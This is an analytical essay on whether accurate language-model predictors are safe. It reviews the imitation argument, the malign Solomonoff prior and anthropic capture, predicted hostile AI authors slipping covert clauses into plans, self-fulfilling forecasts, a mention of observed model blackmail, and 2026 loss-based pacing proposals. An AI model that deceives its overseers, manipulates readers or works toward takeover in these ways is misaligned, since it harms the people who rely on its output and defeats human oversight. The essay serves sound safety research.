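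Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to fit all the data. Suppose the council treasurer always gets three quotes for office paper and accepts the cheapest. A planner that cared only about the price would keep phoning stationers. If a model gives probability one half to a fourth call that never comes, it incurs an excess loss of 0.69 every time. Treating the treasurer as human throughout is also simpler than treating the treasurer as an ordinary human in most contexts and a perfect optimiser in a few. Nor could anybody build a data set of only optimal actions, because people can't recognise which actions are optimal. Cohen and Hutter add that no human has ever planned like a machine that takes over the world just to be sure of achieving its goal. Even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from such a machine.

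This reply works well for limits that often show up in behaviour, but some rarely do. A treasurer who plans one year ahead and one who plans a century ahead may order the same paper, and training can separate them only through text in which they would act differently. A network might also learn to plan before it learns how humans restrict their planning, and so be dangerous partway through training. This worry applies more to half-trained models than to near-perfect ones, in which reducing excess loss has already removed most of the difference from human planning. Krueger also allows that mistakes in imitation may be fairly harmless, and is very unsure how much the problem matters.

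### The character who becomes a superintelligence

In 2022 the essayist Gwern Branwen published a story about an AI that takes over the world. Cohen and Hutter draw an argument from it, though they note that Branwen considers the scenario only plausible enough to discuss. In this argument, an imitator of human text starts making predictions as if its recent output were the opening of a story about a superintelligence. It then continues the story the way it predicts such stories go, with the AI winning.

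Cohen and Hutter doubt the first step. The text in the training data comes from people on Earth, so a good predictor should not favor a stranger explanation unless the prompt itself begins such a story. Someone could write such a prompt deliberately, as the creator of ChaosGPT did by telling the agent to destroy humanity. Even granting the first step, they object to the last, because a human author doesn't know how to take over the world. The story will describe a strategy in general terms, and the superintelligence will win because the author says so. If the author typed the character's actions into a terminal connected to the internet, nothing much would happen, and the same is true of an imitation of the author.

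Their doubt about the first step applies less well to a model in use than to one in training. An agent that has worked for a week has written most of the text in its context, and its instructions may say that it is an AI, so "people on Earth wrote this" is no longer the right explanation. The objection to the last step is stronger, but it assumes that the model writes with no more ability than a human author. A model that expected the next words to come from a capable AI would not share the human author's ignorance.

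### Broadcasters in another universe

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a strange objection in 2016. It concerns an idealised predictor that uses the Solomonoff prior. This predictor assigns a weight to every computer program that could have produced the data so far, and halves that weight for each extra bit of the program's length. How long the program takes to run doesn't affect its weight.

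Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) describes programs that predict what somebody will type next. One simulates the typist and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from the beginning and picks out the typist. It may be shorter than the first, because the universe began in a simpler state than the room is in now. A third simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and output what the typist types. If that universe is simple enough, the third program could be among the shortest.

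Xu thinks a universe where intelligent life could evolve might be very simple to describe. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on or off according to a few rules. Xu guesses that 16 bytes might be enough for those rules, a starting pattern from which intelligent life could evolve, and an instruction for reading out the result, and that 10 to 1,000 bytes is a reasonable range for such a universe. Describing an important decision on Earth might take a million bytes.

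The inhabitants of the simple universe could discover that their physics is simple and conclude that predictors elsewhere give weight to their actions. They could then broadcast accurate predictions of other worlds until an important decision came up, and then broadcast a false prediction that makes somebody build what the broadcasters want. They need only cover worlds worth influencing. If those make up between one universe in a million and one in a billion, and only one decision in a thousand matters, concentrating on them multiplies the broadcasters' weight by 10⁹ to 10¹², or 30 to 40 bits. Christiano and others call this the anthropic update.

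Cohen and Hutter compare two explanations of the data. The first is that it comes from a random important and exploitable world, and the second is that it comes from beings who sometimes broadcast data from such a world. They think the first is much simpler. Both explanations have to specify which world it is and where in that world the data comes from, so adding broadcasters doesn't simplify that part. Cohen and Hutter add that if the second explanation were simpler, we ought to believe it about our own lives.

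Whether the comparison is fair depends on how the beings get into the program. Xu points out that the program doesn't have to include their strategy. It contains only some simple physics, and the beings inside it work out the rest. The question is then whether describing "a universe in which someone eventually decides to do this" takes fewer bits than describing important worlds directly.

Christiano and Cohen argued over this at length under Cohen's *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021). Cohen mainly argued that the inhabitants can't see which parts of their world the program outputs. In his example, the program has 80 output instructions with three possible settings each, which makes 3⁸⁰ (about 10³⁸) combinations, and intelligence doesn't help the inhabitants guess the right one. Christiano replied that they could ignore every output rule they couldn't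 influence and write their message in many places at once. He thought the rules they could influence far outnumber those that read from one camera on Earth. They did not reach agreement.

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to think the argument has no obvious logical flaw. Part of his reason also answers Cohen and Hutter's remark about our own lives. We know that anything that reasons about our universe is part of it. The Solomonoff prior doesn't include this assumption, so it assigns a low probability to its data coming from a robot's sensors rather than the middle of a star. A hypothesis in which somebody cares about decision-makers makes such data more probable. But the broadcasters' universe must also be simple, develop life fairly early, have a great deal of computing power, and contain beings who care very much about influencing other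 universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

A predictor could run into a similar problem, called anthropic capture, without searching through any programs. In anthropic capture, an AI thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to act as its simulators would like. Nick Bostrom discussed this in 2014 as a possible way to control an AI, but others could attempt it too. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi imagines an oracle that people consult before a pivotal decision. The oracle reasons that somebody might want to influence such decisions and could run many short simulations of this exact moment using few resources. If it expects 999 simulations for every real case, it will put 99.9% of its probability on whatever the simulators would show it next.

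I think Cohen and Hutter's reply leaves the matter open for an ideal predictor, since it depends on the lengths of programs that nobody can write down. A language model, however, does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token and cannot simulate a universe to find out what its inhabitants would broadcast. It could follow Matolcsi's reasoning without such a simulation, but pretraining would never have rewarded it for acting on the conclusion. Still, its past accuracy doesn't rule out the idea, because the simulators in the story don't intervene until the moment that matters.

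### What would a human do with overwhelming power?

All of these replies rely on the basic argument, which also faced a more ordinary objection. When a draft of Cohen and Hutter's paper appeared in April 2024 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, one reader agreed with its conclusion but not its reasoning. The reader argued that no human has ever controlled humanity because no human has ever been able to, so we have no data on whether someone who had the chance would refuse it.

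Another participant offered several answers. Very few people would want human extinction, since it would kill their own family and friends and leave a ruler with nobody to rule or be admired by. Most people also value extra wealth less as they get richer, so somebody who receives $10 million will probably invest it rather than risk it all for a chance at $10 trillion. Humans usually gain power gradually, so a good imitator would avoid gaining it very fast. There would also be many imitators, and the others would limit what any one of them could do.

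The objector accepted the point about diminishing returns but not the conclusion. Many people would take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could keep and spend it, and the objector would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people did so. On this view, people gain power slowly more because their abilities are limited than because they don't want it. Imitators are then probably safe because they won't be powerful enough to be dangerous, but relying on that in the long run seemed unwise to the objector.

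The objection succeeds against the claim that humans would decline to take control, since many people in history have taken as much as they could get. The claim that few would go on to cause or allow extinction is stronger, although it is also a guess about a situation nobody has been in. Rare behavior is also more worrying in an imitator than in a person, because a faithful imitator reproduces it as often as it occurs among humans. If one person in a hundred would seize power when offered it, and a thousand copies of the model each get an independent chance, about ten will try.

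The 2022 theorem has the same gap. It limits how much more likely a disaster becomes when the imitator replaces the demonstrator in the same environment. If the demonstrator would behave badly there, the bound allows the imitator to do so too. One commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum post about building AI this way, worried that humans are not safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and that imitations of them would not be either.

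Cohen and Hutter's argument therefore needs the premise that the text comes from humans of ordinary ability in ordinary situations, and that the model keeps predicting text of that kind. The story about the superintelligence is harmless because an author of ordinary ability cannot write a plan for taking over the world that would really work. An author in an ordinary situation also has no opportunity to take it over. A council treasurer's emails meet both conditions. They would no longer meet the first if a user asked for the emails of a treasurer a thousand times cleverer than any who has lived, or the second if the user connected the model to the accounts of every council in the country.

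## The case that a faithful predictor can still be dangerous

When a user asks for the emails of a treasurer cleverer than any who has lived, an accurate predictor has to infer who could have written them, and the most likely author may not be human. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger and colleagues, starts from roughly the situation porby hopes for. It assumes that the model has no aims of its own, gives each output only because it is the best prediction, and stays accurate on unfamiliar prompts. It then examines how using such a model could still end in disaster.

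### Pretraining as a camera on the world

A report by Paul Christiano and others describes a model that predicts what a security camera will show in a vault containing a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, the image stays the same. The model's prediction is then perfect even though the diamond is gone. The model may represent the theft internally, but it outputs only images.

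A language model's "camera" is the process that turns the world into training data. People write, some of their writing reaches the internet, and a company collects part of that, filters it and splits it into tokens. Predicting those tokens well requires information about what shaped the text. A council's minutes, for example, depend on how the members voted, which depends on the budget. Hubinger and colleagues therefore doubt that a strong model could predict well by simulating only one author at a time. They expect it to model an author's immediate surroundings in some detail and the rest of the world more roughly.

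In this picture, the model treats a prompt as evidence recorded by the camera, infers which states of the world most likely led to that recording, and predicts what the camera would record next. The model can also infer earlier states of the world from later events. If somebody will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure is almost certainly in the ground today.

A better predictor can arrive at a more dramatic explanation of the same text because it has more information. Suppose the prompt includes the news that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to be near his family. A model that has learned he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there has been an earthquake.

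Hubinger and colleagues offer this as a way to reason about how a model would generalise. Whether real models work like this is an open question. Rubi Hudson, a co-author of the paper, wrote in *The Case for Predictive Models* (2024) that pretrained models might instead be more like a collection of heuristics with no causal understanding, in which case they would generalise less well.

A user can give the model text to observe but can't establish that the text is true. An honest expert could write "An honest expert wrote the following", but so could a liar, a novelist or an AI. Hubinger and colleagues tried prompting a version of GPT-3.5 for a solution to AI alignment. When they gave it the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists, which is what an article with that title would probably say. When they presented the document as a technical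 report from ARC, a research organisation, the model wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. The second prompt produced text that claimed to solve the problem, but they couldn't tell whether it was the model's best attempt at solving it.

The model also has to infer when a text was written. An article dated 2050 might come from 2050 or be fiction written today. GPT-3.5 seemed to favour fiction, since it tended to use "today" for the actual present even when told otherwise. Another version often judged newspaper articles dated after 2022 to be fake, but accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Hubinger and colleagues think developers could get real forecasts by training on text in date order, or by labelling every text with its date and web address. They aren't sure this would be safer, because the future probably contains more powerful AIs than the present, while a prompt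 describing an astonishing achievement today would need an astonishing explanation.

### Who wrote the rescue plan?

The main danger the paper describes comes from the model's inference about who or what wrote a text. The record of an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from human players in 1990 and from a computer by 2022. The same shift happens with any kind of work once AIs do it better than people.

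A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. A council is deep in debt, and somebody wants a language model to write a rescue plan. To get a good one, they begin the prompt with an auditor's review, which reports that the plan below cleared the debt in a year without cutting a service or raising a tax. Suppose that AIs write 1% of all rescue plans, that one AI plan in 50 would earn such a review, and that only one human plan in 10,000 would. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the author is an AI are

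(0.01 / 0.99) × (0.02 / 0.0001) = 2.02

which is a probability of 67%. The prompt never mentions AI. With the other numbers fixed, the result depends on how few humans could have done the work:

| What the review describes | Human plans that fit | AI plans that fit | Probability of an AI author |
|---|---|---|---|
| A competent plan | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | 1% |
| An unusually good plan | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 17% |
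| A plan that cleared the debt painlessly | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 | 67% |
| A plan beyond almost anyone alive | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50 | 99.5% |

A friendly AI author need not be a problem, but suppose one AI author in ten is hostile and writes plans that look just as good. The probability that the author is hostile then rises from 0.1% for the competent plan to 6.7% for the painless one. A faithful model would therefore answer the third prompt with a hostile author's plan about once in every 15 attempts.

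Hubinger and colleagues worry most about researchers asking a model to predict a complete solution to AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend) published a year from now. Humans are very unlikely to find one in that time, so the most likely source of such a document may be a deceptive AI that published it to manipulate whoever reads the model's prediction. Most hostile AIs might have no interest in doing this, but a few that did would be enough to create the danger.

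A faithful predictor could imitate a hostile superintelligence even if its training data contains no text by one. It only has to give some probability to such an AI existing and have some idea what that AI would do, and people can already do both. The predictor doesn't have to be superintelligent itself to be dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries as hard as possible to write what a hostile superintelligence would write. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, and they think hundreds of such people could threaten humanity's survival.

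The direct evidence that a model may come to predict an AI author for its own text is weak. A version of GPT-3.5 wrote a bland essay on the future of AI and ended it with "This article was written by an AI writer." When the question about the author came at the top of the essay instead, the model named "Sophia". The essay's own style may have made an AI author more probable as it went on. But OpenAI had already trained this model further after pretraining, which might have taught it to call itself an AI. People may also be more likely to name an AI author at the end of an article.

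In 2025 Hubinger returned to the argument in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, this time for models that developers train further with rewards. He imagines four characters such a model could play. Two are AIs of less than human ability, one well-meaning and one hostile, with traits taken from fiction. The other two are a well-meaning and a hostile superintelligence, based on the model's guess about how a real one would behave. A weak model plays the superintelligences badly, so they earn little reward and training selects the fictional AIs. A stronger model plays them well, and training begins to select them. Hubinger thinks the misbehaviour seen so far, such as blackmail, is theatrical because it comes from the fictional characters. A hostile superintelligence character could be much better at hiding.

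A commenter on the essay objected that pretraining data contains hardly any behaviour by misaligned superintelligences, so a model's predictions of them are more likely to be incoherent than brilliant. Hubinger agreed that a literal prediction of a superintelligence would take a lot of optimisation, but he expects developers to apply a lot. He also thinks the concern extends to less extreme characters, because selecting for ability changes the whole mix of characters the model predicts. The objection is a good one against a weak model, whose own planning ability limits the plans it can write for a character. It becomes weaker as models improve, because a model that has learned from harmless text how to make excellent plans can use that skill when it predicts a hostile planner.

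### Why a lower loss does not help

Azazel, the demon hidden inside the model, raises the loss if he inserts his own text during training. Text from a hostile author need not raise it, because if a hostile AI really did write some of the rescue plans in the data, an accurate predictor has to predict that AI's text too.

Suppose a weak model and a nearly perfect one both receive the prompt with the auditor's review. The weak model mixes up the possible authors and produces a plan that nobody could carry out. The nearly perfect model gives the hostile author the right probability and, when it samples that author, reproduces the full plan, including an innocent-looking clause that hands the council's accounts to somebody else. If the model left out the clause, its excess loss would rise. A model with zero excess loss would produce hostile plans exactly as often as they appear in the data, and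 of the same quality.

If the data contains no plans by hostile AIs, the loss doesn't measure how the model predicts them. Lowering the loss may still make the plans it predicts more competent, because the model lowers its loss partly by better understanding finance, persuasion and what readers fail to check.

Better knowledge of the world could help if the model knew that no hostile AI existed and that none was likely to, because it would then give almost no probability to a hostile AI having written the text. But the model's safety would then depend on the world it predicts, since predicting the future is fairly safe only if hostile AIs are unlikely. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a situation in which "we're only safe if we were already going to be safe". Unless users can steer the model away from predicting hostile AIs' text, using it to predict the future does nothing to reduce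 the overall danger.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction can also do harm without a hostile author if people act on it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that forecasts stock prices for investors. If it predicts a fall, investors sell, and their selling drives the price down. Even an investor who wants the price to rise does better by selling once the forecast is out.

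Often more than one forecast would come true. Say a newspaper publishes a model's estimate of the chance that the council will default on its loans. (These numbers are invented too.) If the paper prints 10%, lenders stay calm and the chance really is 10%. If it prints 99%, lenders panic and the chance becomes 99%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but their expected losses differ:

- 10% forecast: −0.1 × log 0.1 − 0.9 × log 0.9 = 0.325
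- 99% forecast: −0.99 × log 0.99 − 0.01 × log 0.01 = 0.056

A model that looked for the forecast with the lowest expected loss would bankrupt the council, even without a long-term plan, because the 99% forecast is the better single prediction. Hubinger and colleagues fear that such a model would generally push the world towards states that are easy to predict, and they note that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. If people refused to act on forecasts that looked terrible, the model would favour futures that are predictable and also look good to readers, who are poor judges of complicated futures.

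According to porby, next-token training gives a model no credit for influencing later text. Hubinger and colleagues agree that nothing in the training data rewards such influence, because the model's predictions never changed that data. But nothing in the data penalises it either, since training includes no case in which a prediction should have changed the outcome and failed to. The data does include people reasoning about the effects of their own forecasts. What a model does once its predictions can affect outcomes therefore depends on how it generalises, which a low loss on old text doesn't show.

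One possible fix is to have the model predict a world in which nobody reads its output. But people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so a prompt describing such a world is suspicious. In a neater version, people commit in advance to ignoring the model's output if a random number generator produces a certain number, and then tell the model that this number came up. The model sees only a report of the number, though, and somebody could have tampered with the generator.

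A model's output can also affect the world when nobody looks at it, if a second AI tries to forecast that output and people read the forecast. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that users probably have to describe a world with no powerful AIs, including friendly ones. They would prefer a model that never considers the effects of its predictions, but they don't know how to train one, or even how to define all the effects it would have to ignore.

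### Asking for a safe author

Hubinger and colleagues propose that users ask for the most useful thing a human could have written, in a world where the author is very likely to be human. This is partly a matter of careful prompting. To make sure the model predicts a real textbook and not an April Fools' joke, a user can add that the book was still online a week later, that experts reviewed it in detail, and that well-known researchers endorsed it. But each addition makes the whole prompt less probable, and the less probable a prompt is, the more likely it is to have a strange explanation.

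A user could make the model less likely to predict text written by an AI by describing a disaster that stopped AI development, such as the destruction of chip factories. The paper's most extreme example is a nuclear war in which enough safety researchers survive to continue their work for decades. Using this example doesn't require anyone to want a war, since the war and the research would happen only in the model's prediction.

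This can go only so far, because the model gives some probability to a hostile superintelligence already existing, and such an AI could fake whatever evidence the prompt contains. If that probability is one in a million, and the prompt describes something humans would achieve with a probability of one in ten million, the hostile explanation is ten times as likely as the human one. This comparison depends on the model's estimates, which may differ from the user's. For example, a model with an excellent grasp of international politics might consider nuclear war far less likely than the user does.

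Training only on older text would lower this limit, because a hidden superintelligence was less likely to exist in the past, but it would mean giving up a lot of data. Developers could instead keep the recent data and prompt the model with an alternative past, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020. But text up to 2022 shows that no such war happened, so a model trained on it may treat a report of the war as fiction, or as a sign that something has tampered with the records. A model whose predictions assume its own existence might also bias any predicted history towards the invention of language models.

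Another proposal is to remove AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns to predict only human authors, even in a world full of AIs. A few missed documents would teach it to predict AI authors too, and nobody knows how to control which rule it learns. Even a perfect filter might fail, because a hostile AI could persuade the council's treasurer to publish its plan under his own name. The model would then reproduce the AI's plan while correctly predicting a human author's text.

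Users could instead accept AI authors and try to make them friendly by describing a world in which companies cooperated closely and built their AIs by some trusted method. But users would need to know which method deserves that trust. If the method doesn't work and the model has learned this, news reports praising it become evidence of a mistake or a deception. Hubinger and colleagues see this approach mainly as a backup in case the attempt to exclude AI authors fails.

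Users could also divide a large job into many small ones and ask for each separately, so that no single prompt is very improbable. They can't pass the result of one job into the next, because a year's research that appears overnight is less likely to be human work than research that takes a year. Each run also adds risk. If each has an independent 1% chance of a hostile author, 100 runs have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Extra runs add little danger if the model already encodes whether hostile AIs are likely and only its users are uncertain, because then either all the runs are safe or none are.

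Two other suggestions avoid part of the problem. One is to ask only for proofs that a computer can check, since it may then matter less who wrote them. In 2023 Hubinger and colleagues thought that almost nothing people want from a powerful AI could take this form, and that a hostile author might still exploit a flaw in the checker or influence a person who read the proof. The other is to ask the model how best to prompt it. Humans are more likely to solve that problem than alignment as a whole, so a solution is less likely to have come from an AI, but users still need a reason to believe that a human wrote it.

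The remaining option is to ask for less. A user can demand better work with each prompt and stop when the answers no longer improve. Beyond that point, greater demands only make an AI author more likely. This method can produce at most what a group of very capable people could achieve in perfect conditions over, say, five years. No human author fits a prompt that demands more, however carefully it is worded.

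Anthropic capture is based on the possibility that the model's data comes from a simulation, and none of these remedies can rule that out. Hubinger and colleagues think that to rule it out, developers would have to change the training itself or find ways to inspect what the model has learned.

A more practical weakness of the whole approach is that people usually improve a prompt by trying variants and keeping the one whose answers look best. This doesn't show which author produced the answers, so someone could follow the advice about human authors and still end up with the hostile author.

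A developer who labels a chatbot's part of a conversation "AI" is asking the model to predict what an AI would write, which Hubinger and colleagues call highly unsafe. If the chatbot instead predicted a helpful human, it would tell users that it was human. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking the model to predict a human who is pretending to be an AI, or having a second model rewrite the answers.

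Companies also train their chatbots with rewards, and it is unclear what that produces. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that the result is still a predictor, with the training acting as a permanent prompt. In that case, a reward for helpfulness could select the prompt "this is a very helpful AI" or the prompt "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", since both earn the reward. The result might instead be an agent that pursues reward, and then no choice of prompt would make it safe.

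### Why they still recommend it

Despite these problems, Hubinger and colleagues call careful prompting of predictors "the safest known way" to get abilities up to the highest human level from an AI, partly because they think training is less likely to produce a deceptive agent when the goal is as simple as prediction. In 2025 Hubinger lowered his estimate that pretraining alone would produce catastrophic misalignment from 5–10% to 1–5%, because base models had continued to behave as predictors as they grew much larger.

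They also think that predicted humans could be very useful. A researcher's good days are much better than their bad ones, so a model that produced one person's best days, one after another, would already be valuable. Predicted people also only have to find an answer, because the person reading the model's output could act on it. That reader could use a solution to alignment even if it came from the survivors of an imaginary nuclear war, who couldn't use it themselves.

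Asking a model for too much is dangerous, but so is waiting while somebody else builds something worse. One argument, which draws on work by Lucassen and others, is that asking a model to predict a world where things went well can be much better than just hoping for one, as long as the model's probability that a hostile superintelligence already exists is well below 50%.

Hubinger and colleagues' last reason concerns problems that nobody has thought of. If a computer simulation of the longest bridge ever built favours steel over concrete, but is known to be less reliable about steel, concrete may still be the wiser choice. They think prediction is like concrete in this comparison. They could describe its dangers at length because it is simple enough to analyse, and they expect that other approaches would reveal similar dangers if people examined them as closely.

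The comparison is with other ways of building powerful AI, so it does little to show that a good predictor is safe in itself. It also assumes careful users, and Hubinger and colleagues consider careless users one of the plan's largest difficulties. A commenter on Hubinger's 2025 essay fully agreed that purely predictive training produces a predictor rather than an agent, but expected many users to immediately ask it to predict what an intelligent agent would do to achieve some goal. According to *The Case for Predictive Models*, reactions to the 2023 paper were mostly positive, but its ideas largely failed to catch on.

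### Two premises about authors

Hubinger and colleagues agree with much of the imitation argument. They think predicting text written only by humans, even unusual ones, is probably fairly safe. Cohen and Hutter likewise assume that every imitated action comes from a human. The disagreement is about whether that assumption still holds when a prompt is demanding.

The premise is true for a system that learns only from human demonstrators. But the internet also contains text by AIs, so the true explanation of a document may be that an AI wrote it. If the work in the document is hard enough, an AI author is more likely than a human one.

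The two proposals also differ in how capable the system is meant to be. Hubinger and colleagues don't expect a pure imitator to do better than the people it learned from. A predictor might, because it can predict people more capable than any in its data if the prompt implies that such people exist. That makes it more useful, but it also means the system may predict text written by an AI. A system that has copied a treasurer's emails for years is certainly copying a human, but if it infers the treasurer from a glowing review, that treasurer might be an AI.

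Human authorship is also a limited safeguard. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a government could ask a predictor for weapon designs from a world where global war had prevented advanced AI. Every author in that world would be human, but a faithful prediction could still contain a working design. Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't extend to help with weapons, but within its limits it still applies to part of a predictor's output. In the third row of the table, it covers the 33% of rescue plans that come from human authors.

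## The case that better prediction is a warning sign

Cohen and Hutter rely on the predicted author having ordinary human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a model trained on such authors need not be limited to ordinary ability itself. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how much its models' predictions had improved as their abilities grew.

### Predicting an author can be harder than being one

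Yudkowsky argued that predicting a text can take far more ability than producing it. He was answering the common reassurance that language models can't become cleverer than the people who wrote their training text, because companies only train the models to imitate it.

One of his examples is a list in which each row gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Anyone with a computer can write such a row by multiplying two primes. A predictor reads the product first and has to factorise it, and much of today's encryption depends on how hard that is. Suppose the primes have 300 digits each and the smaller one comes first. A model that can't factorise the product can at best spread its probability evenly over all the 300-digit primes, so its total loss on that row is about 684 higher than that of a model that can. Training therefore still favours improvement long after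 the model has matched whoever wrote the list.

This extra ability may not show in the model's output. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which mistakes they will make. If she plays that person, she will make those mistakes, but she isn't necessarily as error-prone herself. Similarly, an accurate imitation of a mediocre treasurer would contain mediocre accounting, even if the model could do better.

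In the main reply, a commenter accepts that the task doesn't cap ability at human level, but rejects Yudkowsky's claim that it is harder than being a human. Human brains also predict what their senses will deliver, and doing that perfectly would mean understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood. Neither people nor models come close, since both have limited computing power and use it where it reduces their errors most. Predicting somebody's random mistakes would be like predicting lottery numbers, so a real model would use hardly any of its computing power on them. The commenter concludes that what a loss function would reward in the limit reveals very little about what a real model will learn. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to refute the claim that imitation limits ability.

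That refutation still holds after the reply, but the exchange shows that "near-perfect prediction" is ambiguous. It could mean predicting every kind of text almost as well as any predictor could, in which case a near-perfect model can break codes. If it only means coming that close on average, the model may fail on every row of primes, because such rows are so rare. Only measurement can show what real models have learned as their predictions improved.

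### OpenAI's measurements

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models on code held out of their training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model.

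To make these losses easier to picture, the last column below converts each one to the single probability that the model would have to assign to every correct token to get that loss.

| Model | Loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |
| Range where Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

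Only seven percentage points, from 40% to 47%, separate GPT-4 from models that do original mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. He adds that he doesn't know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them today (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). In a comment on the graph, reproduced by Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

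For the independent evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the faster rate continued, the loss would fall from the unreleased model's 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with nearly a year and a half at the earlier rate.

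The acceleration may be partly an artefact. OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but mentions a separate concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Critics also point out that recent models train more heavily on code, which would help them on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked this on open-weight models. Their losses on web text, code and miscellaneous data correlated strongly, so the choice of test text may matter less than the critics feared.

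### How near perfect are these models?

Nobody can say how near perfect these models are, because nobody knows the entropy floor of OpenAI's code. Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the difficulties with using the measure. If the floor were 0.70, the unreleased model would have an excess loss of 0.032 and would be close to the best possible predictor of that code. If the floor were 0.40, the excess would be 0.332, about ten times as much. The published figures are consistent with both cases. Each new record low loss shows only that the floor is no higher than that loss.

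Researchers who study how loss depends on scale do estimate something like a floor. They train many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fit a curve such as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that the fit determines. As N and D grow without limit, the last two terms disappear and the loss approaches E, which these researchers call the irreducible loss. But E comes from extrapolating far beyond any network that anyone has trained, and it describes one way of building and training networks. A better design might go below it. On the list of primes, for example, a fit to networks that can't factorise would put E well above zero for the digits of the primes, although their true entropy, given the product, is zero.

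Outsiders can't fit such a curve to OpenAI's models anyway. Raschka would like to see the same graph plotted against training compute, which the post left out.

Other companies' figures don't help locate the floor either. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the losses of the company's Claude models. They run from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, and 0.225 for a model it has kept internal. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each company measures loss on its own data in its own units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the curves, even though Claude's losses look close to perfect next to OpenAI's 0.732.

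Differences between tokenizers can alone produce a large gap in loss per token. Suppose two models both give the word "councillor" a probability of 0.3, which is a loss of 1.20. If one model's tokenizer treats the word as a single token and the other's splits it into three, their losses per token are 1.20 and 0.40. The second model looks three times better, although both predict the word equally well. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token.

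Models with different tokenizers can easily be compared by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could also fairly easily build one test set for all the leading companies. A shared test would show which company's model predicts that text best, but not how far the best model was from the lowest possible loss, or how well it predicted other kinds of text. A safety argument that begins "once the excess loss is near zero" therefore depends on a condition that nobody can currently check.

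### A limit on loss

Pachocki wants developers to treat low loss as a reason for caution. He proposes that they commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. After reaching the milestone, developers could move on to the next limit, which would have its own milestone.

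He prefers loss to ordinary tests because it sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, and because models don't reach the top of the scale as they do on benchmarks. It might also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning starts, which matters if that stage is itself risky. It also works the same way no matter how much of the research AIs are doing.

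Porby and Pachocki draw opposite conclusions from a falling loss. Porby argues that a lower excess loss leaves less room for an inner agent to change the output, while Pachocki proposes that developers stop and check when the loss gets lower. Both could be right, since a model with no aims of its own can still do a great deal for whoever prompts it or trains it further. But Pachocki doesn't count a low loss as evidence that a model is safe. For that he requires better monitoring and tests in which people try to break the developer's safety case. In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O’Shei (2026) similarly argues that developers can't tell from perplexity what an agent will do with a key that gives it access to other software.

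Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees with Pachocki about the danger. He writes that developers are so uncertain about alignment that they must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", in which AIs build better AIs. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be. But he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

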